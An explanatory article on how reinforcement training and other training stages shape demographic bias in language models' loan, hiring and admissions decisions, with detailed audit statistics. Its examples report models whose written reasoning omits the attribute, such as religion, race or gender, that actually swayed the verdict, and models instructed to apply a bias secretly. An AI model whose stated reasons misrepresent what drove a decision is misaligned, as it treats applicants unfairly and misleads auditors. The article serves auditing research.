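# How reinforcement training changes demographic bias in language model decisions

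## Models that decide about people, and how they are trained

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The same model can answer questions, write code or decide on applications. If it is told to act as a loan officer and given an applicant's income, credit score and debts, it writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and ends with "approve" or "reject". When researchers change only the applicant's name, gender or religion, the decision sometimes changes too, and the reasoning usually doesn't mention that this detail affected it. Developers train these models in several stages. One of the last is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers disagree about what this stage does to the effect of a name or religion on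 a decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025. The model rejects one version of a loan application from an applicant called Miguel Garcia and approves another, although the two differ only by an added sentence on religious affiliation. Its reasoning doesn't mention religion in either case. Instead, it treats the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in one case and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the other. A single pair like this could be due to chance, since the model's answers vary from run to run, but across 2,500 applications it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

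The reasoning differs more in another pair from the same model, in which a 55-year-old janitor reports an income of $156,564 and requests $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application describes the janitor as Caucasian, the model treats the income as implausible for the job, raises possible fraud and rejects the loan. When the application describes the janitor as African American, the model treats the same income as strong and approves the loan.

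A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of one application that differ only in the attribute under test. A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. An *unverbalized bias* is a bias that the chain of thought does not cite as a reason for the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues count it as citing religion when the reasoning dismisses religion as "not a factor", but not when it only repeats the applicant's religion without using it. They call a bias unverbalized when the model cites the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For the religion example the share was 12.4%. They treat the chain of thought as one more output to check against behaviour. The term does not imply concealment, since an attribute can be missing from the chain of thought for any number of reasons.

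### Bias and discrimination

Arcuschin and colleagues use *bias* descriptively, to mean a systematic change in a model's decisions caused by an attribute of the input, whether or not the change is unfair. For example, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, showed a bias towards formal writing in a loan decision. It rejected a $73,937 holiday loan when the applicant wrote casually and approved it when the applicant wrote formally, with the same income and credit score of 743. Whether such a bias is a problem may depend on whether the model is deciding on a loan or hiring someone to write letters. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call a detected bias a candidate for further audit, not a finding of discrimination.

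What counts as unlawful discrimination can change while the model stays the same. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and a regulation under it long recognised disparate-impact liability. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes this as a ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Two organisations sued in October to stop it. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

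The change matters most for attributes that correlate with membership in a protected group but don't name the group. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model in the same family, approved loan applications in flawless English 3.5 points more often than the same applications with grammatical errors. No rule specifically protects people who make grammatical errors, but a lender that used this model could still disadvantage immigrants, and a test of the model's effects is the legal tool that would catch this.

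### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and scoring used at every stage of training for a family of open models. The smaller model in the family has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

The first stage produces a *base model*, which can only predict text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from crawled sources and academic documents, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents in a shorter run. At each position, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next. Nobody judges whether the text is fair or true. If names, religions and money are regularly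 linked in the text, the model learns the pattern because doing so improves its predictions.

All training after the base model is called *post-training*. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which uses the same prediction rule on prompts paired with example answers, so that the model learns to reproduce the answers. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples. Other models wrote many of the answers, including QwQ-32B for mathematics and code and DeepSeek-R1 for conversation and safety. Because SFT trains a model to match the example answers whether or not they are correct, the model can learn the habits of the models that wrote them as well as their solutions.

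*Preference training* uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers have mostly used preference training to align models with human values and tastes, but the preferences need not come from people. To improve Olmo 3's reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. They relied on the larger model being the better reasoner.

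*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is post-training that uses automatically checkable signals instead of models of human preference (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The model is given questions without example answers to copy. It writes its own attempts, and a program scores them. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, and the code checker runs the submitted program against test cases. A third kind of checker tests whether an answer obeyed explicit constraints in the prompt.

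Some developers depart from this conventional order. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models before and after post-training, lists Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. Several models in the comparison have a saved copy for each stage, so a researcher studying bias can test each copy on the same counterfactual pairs and see where an effect appears or fades.

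### How a score becomes a change in the model

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

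Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, and a cap keeps any single update small.

Take a group of 8, the size that *WildTrace* (2026) used when training a version of Olmo 3, and suppose that 2 of the 8 answers are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one; they add up to 1.5, which over 8 answers gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The pushes up and down cancel over the group. (This takes the standard deviation over the whole group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by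 7 instead of 8 would give slightly smaller numbers.)

More generally, if a share *p* of the answers is right, each right answer gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rare right answers therefore get large values, such as about +2.65 for a single right answer among 8. When all 8 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because they say doing so gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. Without that division, the right answers in the worked case get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

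Two features of this calculation matter for demographic bias. First, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including the tokens of the chain of thought. A correct answer with misleading reasoning receives the same +1.73 as one with honest reasoning, so rewarding correctness does not directly train the model to state its real reasons. Second, the formula works with rewards from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score answers, while most later work uses a program. The formula would work equally well if the scores measured something about loan decisions.

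### Side effect or target

RLVR on mathematics and code does not include decisions about applicants. *DeepSeekMath*'s reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions, all related to two collections of mathematics problems. Some school word problems name people, but the model does not have to approve or reject them. If a model treats a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia differently after such training, the change is a side effect of updates that made correct solutions more likely but also altered parameters used in loan decisions. The reward did not depend on how the model treated demographic groups, so the direction of the change is hard to predict from the training setup alone.

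Side effects like these do occur. Tu and colleagues group several under the name "RLVR tax", including a greater tendency to answer when the model does not know. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, left 81. They add that the tax is not unique to RLVR, and their figures support this: a 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate R1's reasoning through SFT went from 2,492 unanswered questions to 76. Side effects can also be welcome. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 65.3 on its developers' safety tests after DPO, 68.8 after reinforcement learning and 83.6 after a much longer run of it, although the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage had no safety category.

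Reinforcement learning may change decisions about applicants less than SFT does. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, with GRPO on its own answers and with SFT on answers by DeepSeek-R1. SFT moved the model's predictions away from their starting point sooner and further, and lowered its scores more on most tests of general knowledge. This is expected, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. However, SFT needed a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about fifty times higher than GRPO did, and that alone would produce larger changes. They also did not test decisions about people, where a shift of two or three points would be large for the applicants even though it would be small on a mathematics benchmark.

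Few finished models have had RLVR only on mathematics and code. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, had reinforcement learning on roughly 105,000 prompts, of which about half are mathematics or code and some 29% test whether the model follows instructions. The remaining fifth are general conversation, where another language model, which can have its own biases, grades the answers between 0 and 1, often for overall quality. Unless the training data are known, a difference between a released reasoning model and its predecessor is therefore weak evidence about the effect of verifiable rewards.

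Reinforcement learning on the decision task itself can directly reward or penalize demographic bias. Suppose a lender samples 8 verdicts on one application, 2 of them approvals, and rewards agreement with its loan officers' past decisions. If the officers approved this applicant, the two approvals get +1.73 and the six rejections get −0.58. If the officers also approved one religious group more readily than another with the same finances, religion helps to predict the reward, and training will tend to strengthen the model's use of it. If the lender instead withheld the reward whenever the two versions of a counterfactual pair got different verdicts, training would push the model to use religion less. In both cases the reward partly measures the demographic effect, whether or not the lender intended it, so results from such training are weak evidence about the effects of training on mathematics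 problems.

Researchers' expectations about training and demographic bias fall into roughly six views, several of which could be true at once of different models or attributes:

- Reinforcement learning shifts which attributes matter without making the model more open about them, as Arcuschin and colleagues suggest from a comparison of two models with a common base.
- Pre-training, the making of the base model, sets the bias, and later stages barely move it.
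- Post-training teaches a model to keep an attribute out of its stated reasons while the attribute goes on affecting the decision.
- Training a model to reason at length reduces demographic effects, because the reasoning ties the verdict to income, experience and other relevant facts.
- Long reasoning adds to demographic effects, because it gives the model more room to build a case for a verdict that the attribute has already tilted.
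- The effect depends on the reward, so that reinforcement learning on decisions about people will strengthen or remove a bias according to which decisions earn a high score.

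## How the size of a hidden demographic effect is measured

Testing any of these views means comparing small effects, such as three percentage points before a stage of training and two points after it. Whether the difference means anything depends on how auditors measured the effects. The most fully automated method so far is a pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It takes a model and a set of applications and lists the model's unverbalized biases. They ran it on loan, job and university applications.

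### From applications to a list of biases

The pipeline first uses a model to turn each application into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm then divides the applications into ten groups. OpenAI's o3 model receives 30 applications, three from each group, and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. For loans, it proposed 256 attributes, of which 65 were duplicates. Because o3 receives only the applications and not the audited model's answers, it can't pick an attribute just because it happened to match a few early decisions. However, the pipeline will miss any bias involving an attribute that o3 doesn't propose.

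For each attribute, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to produce the counterfactual pairs. For gender in hiring, one version of a resume might be headed "Allison Kelly (She/her)" and the other "Allen Kelly (He/him)", with everything else unchanged.

Many attributes are harder to change without changing something else. When GPT-4.1-mini varied the prestige of a candidate's school, it often compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. When it shortened resumes to test for a bias towards long ones, it cut out accomplishments. To catch such cases, GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per attribute from 1 to 5 on how cleanly they isolate the attribute, and the pipeline drops the attribute unless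 at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 attributes, or 42%. Most of these were in hiring, where 167 of 257 attributes failed, compared with 39 of 191 for loans. A human rated 75 of the pairs and was within one point of GPT-5.2 on 80% of them. That is reasonable agreement, but on a five-point scale, some flawed pairs could still pass.

The pipeline next applies the verbalization filter in two steps. The audited model first answers the original applications, and the pipeline drops any attribute cited as a reason in more than 30% of the answers. The model then decides on both versions of each pair, starting with 200 applications and moving to larger samples in later stages. The pipeline applies the same 30% limit to the discordant pairs, where the two decisions differ.

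Because of this filter, the final list can omit some of the model's largest biases. In one hiring run, moving the candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points. Location is not on the list because the model's reasoning cited it in every case where the two decisions differed. A bias can also drop off the list without getting smaller if training makes the model more likely to mention it, so a lower count of unverbalized biases after training does not necessarily mean the model is less biased.

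### Counting the discordant pairs

The attributes that remain go through a statistical test. Let *D*⁺ be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the attribute, *D*⁻ the number in which it approves only the version without it, and *N* the number of all pairs. The effect size is

Δ = (D⁺ − D⁻) / N

This is the same as the approval rate with the attribute minus the approval rate without it, because pairs with two equal decisions add the same amount to both rates. The flip rate counts discordant pairs whichever side they favour:

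F = (D⁺ + D⁻) / N

Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the effect size, and the variance of that contribution is F − Δ². The standard error of the effect size, which describes how far the estimate would typically vary from one sample of applications to another, is therefore

SE(Δ) = √((F − Δ²) / N)

McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, asks whether *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ differ by more than chance would explain. If the attribute has no net effect, each discordant pair is like the toss of a fair coin. The difference between heads and tails over *D*⁺ + *D*⁻ tosses has a standard deviation of √(D⁺ + D⁻), so the test statistic is

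z = (D⁺ − D⁻) / √(D⁺ + D⁻)

Two hypothetical models each decide on 2,500 pairs of loan applications. Their effect sizes are the same, but the second model changes its decision much more often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved only with the attribute (D⁺) | 130 | 300 |
| Approved only without it (D⁻) | 75 | 245 |
| Flip rate | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| Effect size (Δ) | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Standard error of Δ | 0.0057 | 0.0093 |
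| z | 3.84 | 2.36 |
| p-value | about 0.0001 | about 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attribute had no net effect. On its own, each result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but that threshold is too lenient for an audit that tests 100 attributes. If none of the attributes had any effect, about five would still pass by luck, and the probability that at least one would pass is above 99% if the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 attributes it becomes 0.0005, so only model A's result counts as a finding. The example is close to the real audit, where between 66 and 99 loan attributes per model reached this test.

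Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses real effects as a result. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), an audit with 330 tests across 11 models, uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings among all findings below 5%. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. The threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as Bonferroni's, and the thresholds for later ones are looser. Model B's result could pass this procedure only if at least 37 of the 100 attributes had p-values about as small.

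Arcuschin and colleagues also test for significance after every stage, which saves money but increases the risk of a false positive. To compensate, they use much stricter thresholds early on. When a fraction *t* of the applications has been used, the required *z* is the final *z* divided by √t. With a final significance threshold of 0.0005, *z* must reach about 3.5 at the end, but 12.3 after the first 200 of 2,500 applications. The pipeline also stops testing an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together these rules cut the cost by roughly a third, to about $5,000 for seven models and three tasks.

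Across those runs, the pipeline reported 52 biases. Arcuschin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each, and a third of the intervals include zero, which is odd for effects that passed such strict thresholds. The likely reason is that they used the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent groups and ignores the pairing, so the intervals are wider than the paired data suggest. For example, they report an effect of 3.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4's preference for applicants with a minority religion, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.0. Their p-value corresponds to a *z* of about 4.9, which implies a standard error of only 0.75 points and an interval from about 2.2 to 5.2.

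### How well the pipeline finds planted biases

To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They used 20 attributes and planted a bias in each direction, once secretly and once openly, for a total of 80 cases. In the secret cases, they told the model to approve or reject according to the attribute and never mention it, so the pipeline should report the bias. In the open cases, they told the model to explain that it was using the attribute, so the pipeline should filter the bias out. The pipeline handled 74 of the 80 cases correctly (92.5%), including all 40 open cases and 34 of the 40 secret ones. In the six misses, the effect was significant, but the detector wrongly concluded that the model had cited the attribute.

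These results are better evidence that the pipeline's logic is sound than that it can detect small biases. A model told to always approve one group and always reject another has a far larger bias than the effects of 1.5 to 6 points in the real audit. None of the 80 cases includes a model without a planted bias, so they also don't show how often the pipeline raises a false alarm.

The detector is a language model, GPT-5-mini, that reads each chain of thought and judges whether it cites the attribute. On 100 responses, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time. Chance alone would give about 51% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. The two humans, both from the research team, reached a kappa of 0.74 with each other, which suggests the task is somewhat ambiguous. GPT-5-mini made errors on 10% of the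 responses where the humans were confident and on a third of those where they were not.

It erred more often by marking a citation where the humans found none, which removes real unverbalized biases from the list. The exact cutoff of 30% matters fairly little, because only about 8% of attributes with at least one discordant pair had citation rates between 20% and 40%. Most were either almost never cited or cited more than half the time.

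Arcuschin and colleagues also repeated the loan audit of Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. All five runs found a gender bias, four found biases towards proficient English and formal tone, and two found a bias towards minority ethnicity. Runs that found the same bias agreed on its direction. A bias that appears in only two of five runs may well be real but too weak for the pipeline to detect reliably, so its absence from a single run is poor evidence that the model lacks it. This is a problem for comparisons between two models that rest on one run each.

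### Effect size, flip rate and group disparity

Models A and B have the same effect size, but model B's flip rate is more than twice as high. The audit collects one answer per version, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, and this variation alone produces discordant pairs. Suppose the model approves an application with probability *q* on each run, whatever the attribute. Two answers will then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 2% for a clear case with *q* at 0.99, but 50% for a borderline case with *q* at 0.5. A model for which many applications are borderline will have a high flip rate even if the attribute has no effect on its decisions.

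On average, this randomness doesn't change the effect size Δ. If the approval probability is *q*₁ with the attribute and *q*₀ without it, a pair favours the attribute with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₀) and disfavours it with probability *q*₀(1 − *q*₁). The difference between the two is exactly *q*₁ − *q*₀. The randomness does make Δ less precise, which is why model B has the larger standard error. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same principle to test whether ChatGPT gives stereotyped answers to users with male or female names. It subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, since either could arise by chance.

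In real audits, the share of pairs affected can be far larger than the net effect. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, whether people described in census records earned more than $50,000. The two records in each pair differed only in the person's sex. In 443 of 5,000 pairs (9%), the model's two answers differed when it reasoned first but agreed when it did not. Of these, 231 favoured the male version and 212 the female one, a net effect of 0.4 percentage points. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

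Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found a more extreme case in emergency medicine. They had five models assign urgency scores to 9,346 patients, each described once as male and once as female. Nemotron-3-Super gave the two versions different scores in 43.8% of pairs, the highest rate of the five. Yet the female version got the less urgent score 92 times for every 100 times the male version did, or in roughly 1,960 pairs against 2,130, a net difference of less than two percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, gave the less urgent score to the female version more than twice as often as to the male one. An audit that ranked the models by flip rate alone would have put Nemotron first and missed DeepSeek's more lopsided treatment of women.

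A high flip rate is a problem even when there is no net effect. A patient whose urgency rating depends on an irrelevant word, or on chance, is not assessed consistently, even if this affects men and women equally. The effect size measures whether one group loses out overall, so it can miss this instability in individual results, whose frequency the flip rate measures.

*Group disparity* is the difference between two groups' overall approval rates. If the groups contain two versions of the same applications, it equals Δ, though the sign may differ. With real applicants, group disparity and Δ can differ greatly. Suppose a model approves applicants based only on whether their income is above a certain level, and 60% of one group but 45% of another earn enough. The group disparity is 15 percentage points, but Δ and the flip rate are both zero because changing an applicant's group never changes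 the decision. Whether the disparity is acceptable depends on whether the income rule is acceptable, which counterfactual pairs can't show because both versions of an application have the same income.

### Placebo pairs

To interpret a flip rate, researchers need to know how often the model would have changed its decision anyway. They can measure this with a *placebo pair*, two versions that are identical or differ only in a way that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% flip rate alone doesn't show a large gender effect.

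Sampling the same prompt twice is the simpler kind of placebo, and it shows how much the model's decisions vary by chance. For Gemini-3-Flash, Young and Matthews measured a flip rate of 11.7% between male and female versions. Removing name, age and gender from the text lowered the rate to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% they got by repeating identical prompts. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the 11.7%, but some other edit of similar length might have caused many of the same flips.

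Comparing a demographic edit with a paraphrase can show whether the edit affects a model's decisions more than rewording alone, but the paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues found that the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as they increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%. A gender swap may change a single word, so comparing it with a heavily rewritten paragraph would make almost any model look unbiased. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that matched the length of each edit, then used them to recheck a published benchmark in which two Llama models decide on the care of 100 patients. None of the gender edits had an effect distinguishable from that of the paraphrases.

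They also compared the same edits with repeated sampling. On the larger model, swapping gender changed the answers by more than sampling noise on two of three questions, but it didn't exceed the effect of a paraphrase on either one. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded sampling noise, but only 2 of those also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline doesn't account for all of the drop from 14 to 2. Even so, an audit that uses only repeated sampling is likely to attribute some changed answers to gender that almost any edit would have caused.

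The paraphrase test can also be too strict. Rewording a patient's complaint may change its meaning slightly, in which case the paraphrase has a real effect and makes the threshold too high. With 100 patients, moderate effects are easy to miss. Most of the measures that Yang and colleagues use also ignore direction. They test whether a gender swap changes the answer more than a paraphrase does, so an edit that always shifts answers towards approval could fail if paraphrases shift them by as much in random directions. When Yang and colleagues tested direction on another task, they found a clear gender effect.

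Arcuschin and colleagues describe no placebo pairs. They test the net effect, so random flips can't produce false findings beyond the 5% error rate that their correction allows. A demographic edit could still produce a false finding if it also changes something else in a consistent direction. Their closest equivalent to a placebo test is a follow-up to a hiring bias towards Spanish speakers, in which they added fluency in other languages to the same resumes. On 200 pairs per model, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models they tried, while French and German had average effects close to zero, so adding a line about a language is not enough to produce the effect. They caution that these estimates are imprecise, and Mandarin raised acceptance by 5.5 points in one of the models.

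### Log-odds

All the measures so far start from final decisions. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) instead measured the probability the model gave to "yes". They had a language model write 70 decision scenarios, such as granting a loan, a visa or parole, in which "yes" is always good for the person. They then filled in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 9,450 prompts for Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Several later studies, including those by Pan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, build on this approach.

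Tamkin and colleagues took the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, rescaled them so that they add up to 1, and converted the resulting probability of "yes", *p*, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A regression then estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the log-odds of a "yes" relative to a white 60-year-old man, while allowing the effect to vary between scenarios. This estimate is the *discrimination score*. A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1 would raise a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%.

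The score uses log-odds instead of probabilities because the same preference changes a probability near 0 or 1 less than one near 0.5. If the model says "yes" to the reference person with a probability of 95%, a score of +1 for another person raises the probability only to 98%. Averaging probability differences over many easy decisions would make a strong preference look tiny. In log-odds, the preference has the same size at any starting probability.

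Log-odds can also change when the decision doesn't. If the probability of approval falls from 95% to 85%, the log-odds fall by 1.2, but a model that always gives its more likely answer approves both versions, so the pair doesn't count as a flip. A model that samples its answers would reject the second version more often, but an auditor would need many pairs to notice. In one task from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B reads a biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a highly significant effect, but flipped the decision only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The model was so sure of most answers that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed them. Log-odds are therefore better for detecting that a model uses gender than for estimating how many people this would affect.

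Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 had positive scores for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and negative scores for people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt implied these traits only through a name. When they rewrote the scenarios in several styles, including bullet points and sloppy typing, the effects mostly kept the same direction.

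Yang and colleagues reran the 70 scenarios on two Llama 3.1 models, with matched paraphrases as placebos. None of the 14 demographic contrasts differed significantly from the paraphrases on either model, even though describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds by 1.00, which looks like a large effect. They point out that this doesn't overturn the results for Claude 2.0, since the models are different. Their tests here also ignored direction, so the Llama models may still have a consistent preference about as strong as the effect of a paraphrase.

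Measuring log-odds also has practical limits. Companies often don't release the probabilities for their closed models. When a model reasons first, its reasoning has usually determined the answer before the "yes" or "no", so the log-odds at that point mostly reflect that one chain of thought. Sampling repeatedly and counting the answers is often the only way to audit reasoning models.

### Are the reported effects lower bounds?

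Arcuschin and colleagues write that their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds, because the Bonferroni correction, the strict early thresholds and the quality check all suppress borderline detections. This is a good argument that they missed some biases, and there are probably more than 52 among the attributes they tested. But the same filters push the estimated size of each detected bias upward, because every estimate includes some random error, and a weak effect passes a strict threshold only when that error makes it look stronger.

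Suppose an attribute has a true effect of 1.5 points, and an audit like the one of model A measures it with a standard error of 0.57 points. To pass the significance threshold of 0.0005, the estimate must reach about 2.0 points. This happens in roughly one audit in five, and the average estimate in those audits is about 2.3 points, about 50% above the true effect. Stopping early inflates the estimate further, because the pipeline stops when the estimate happens to be high.

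This inflation should be small for the strongest findings and considerable for those that only just passed the threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that an audit with 1,600 pairs, a flip rate of 20% and a threshold of 0.001 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points, which is larger than the 3.4-point average of the 52 reported effects. With a flip rate of 5%, at the low end of what they observed, the audit would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 2.3 points.

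One of their robustness checks is consistent with this. They took four hiring attributes that the pipeline had flagged as biases and five that it had not, rewrote each attribute's pairs three times, and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B without early stopping or a verbalization filter. The flagged attributes had effects between 0.2 and 2.6 points, averaging about 1.6, whereas the main hiring audit had reported 2.7 to 5.1 points in favour of Black, female or Spanish-speaking candidates. The five other attributes, such as willingness to relocate, averaged about 2.0 points. Most of the original findings came from other models, so this is not a clean replication, but it does not support the idea that the published effect sizes are minimums.

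An estimate could also be too low, because a model may not always infer race from a name. A pair of applications that differ only in the name can therefore understate the effect of race itself. Tamkin and colleagues' weaker results with names are consistent with this. Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors. The safest way to compare a bias before and after training is to choose the attributes in advance, run every application through both models, and report every effect, significant or not.

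### What a two-point effect means in practice

With an effect of 2.2 points, as in the invented example, a lender deciding on 1,000 applications would approve 22 more if every applicant had the favoured attribute than if none did. When approval rates are around 50%, an effect of 2 points means that one group is approved 50% of the time and the other 48%, a ratio of 0.96. This is well above the threshold in the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb for hiring that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The same 2-point effect is a larger relative difference when approvals are rare. If the approval rates are 10% and 8%, the ratio is 0.80, which is right at the threshold.

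The guideline concerns disparate impact, a kind of liability that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has now removed from its lending regulation. It measures group disparity by comparing the selection rates of real groups. Treating an applicant worse because of race is disparate treatment instead, and the law sets no minimum size for it. A lender that rejects even one person because of race breaks the law, no matter how balanced its overall approval rates are.

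The audit measures an average effect, so it doesn't show which applicants lost a loan because of the attribute. Model A favoured one side in 130 pairs and the other in 75, but in some of the 130 pairs the decisions would have differed even if the two applications had been identical. To identify the affected applicants, an auditor would have to submit both versions of each application many times and compare how often the model approves each version.

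## What audits of lending and hiring decisions find

Audits of finished models mostly find similar gender effects but conflicting racial effects. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions. Every gender effect they reported favoured women, and every racial effect favoured minorities. But in two audits of mortgage decisions, most of the models treated Black applicants, or applicants from minority neighbourhoods, worse than white ones with the same finances. The audits differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why their results conflict.

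### Seven models, three kinds of decision

The seven models all date from 2025. Each decided whether to interview candidates for a software job (1,336 resumes), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students (1,500 applications). The loan and admissions applications were synthetic. The models reasoned in writing before each decision.

The pipeline reported 52 unverbalized biases, of which 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion. All 46 favour women or minorities. The table gives the largest effect in the main results for each model and task, in percentage points.

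| Model | Women, hiring | Women, loans | Women, admissions | Minorities, hiring | Minorities, loans | Minorities, admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 2.1 | – | 3.3 | – | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 | – | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.1 | – | 3.1 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 | – |
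| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | – | – | 3.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Gemini's 4.3-point gap in admissions comes from pairs of applicants like Christopher and Christina Taylor, who have the same perfect grades, SAT score of 1130 and lawn care business. In its reasoning, the model treats Christopher's test score as a "significant hurdle" and rejects him, but suggests that Christina's score may not reflect her real potential and admits her.

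A dash in the table means either that the effect was not significant or that the pipeline dropped the attribute because the model's reasoning cited it. A dash therefore doesn't show that the model treated both groups equally, and the table would omit a bias against women or minorities that a model openly gave as a reason. Excluding Grok, citation accounts for 83% of the attributes that didn't make a model's list.

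The 46 findings also overlap, because the pipeline often tests the same attribute in several ways, for example by changing pronouns in one set of pairs and first names in another. Claude Sonnet 4 has four gender findings in hiring alone. Counting each model once per task leaves 13 findings for gender and 11 for race or ethnicity, which is still far too consistent to be chance. But all the models judged the same edited applications, so a flaw in the edits could push them all the same way. For example, one of the edits that signalled race added membership of a historically Black fraternity to the resume, and a recruiter might count any fraternity membership in a candidate's favour.

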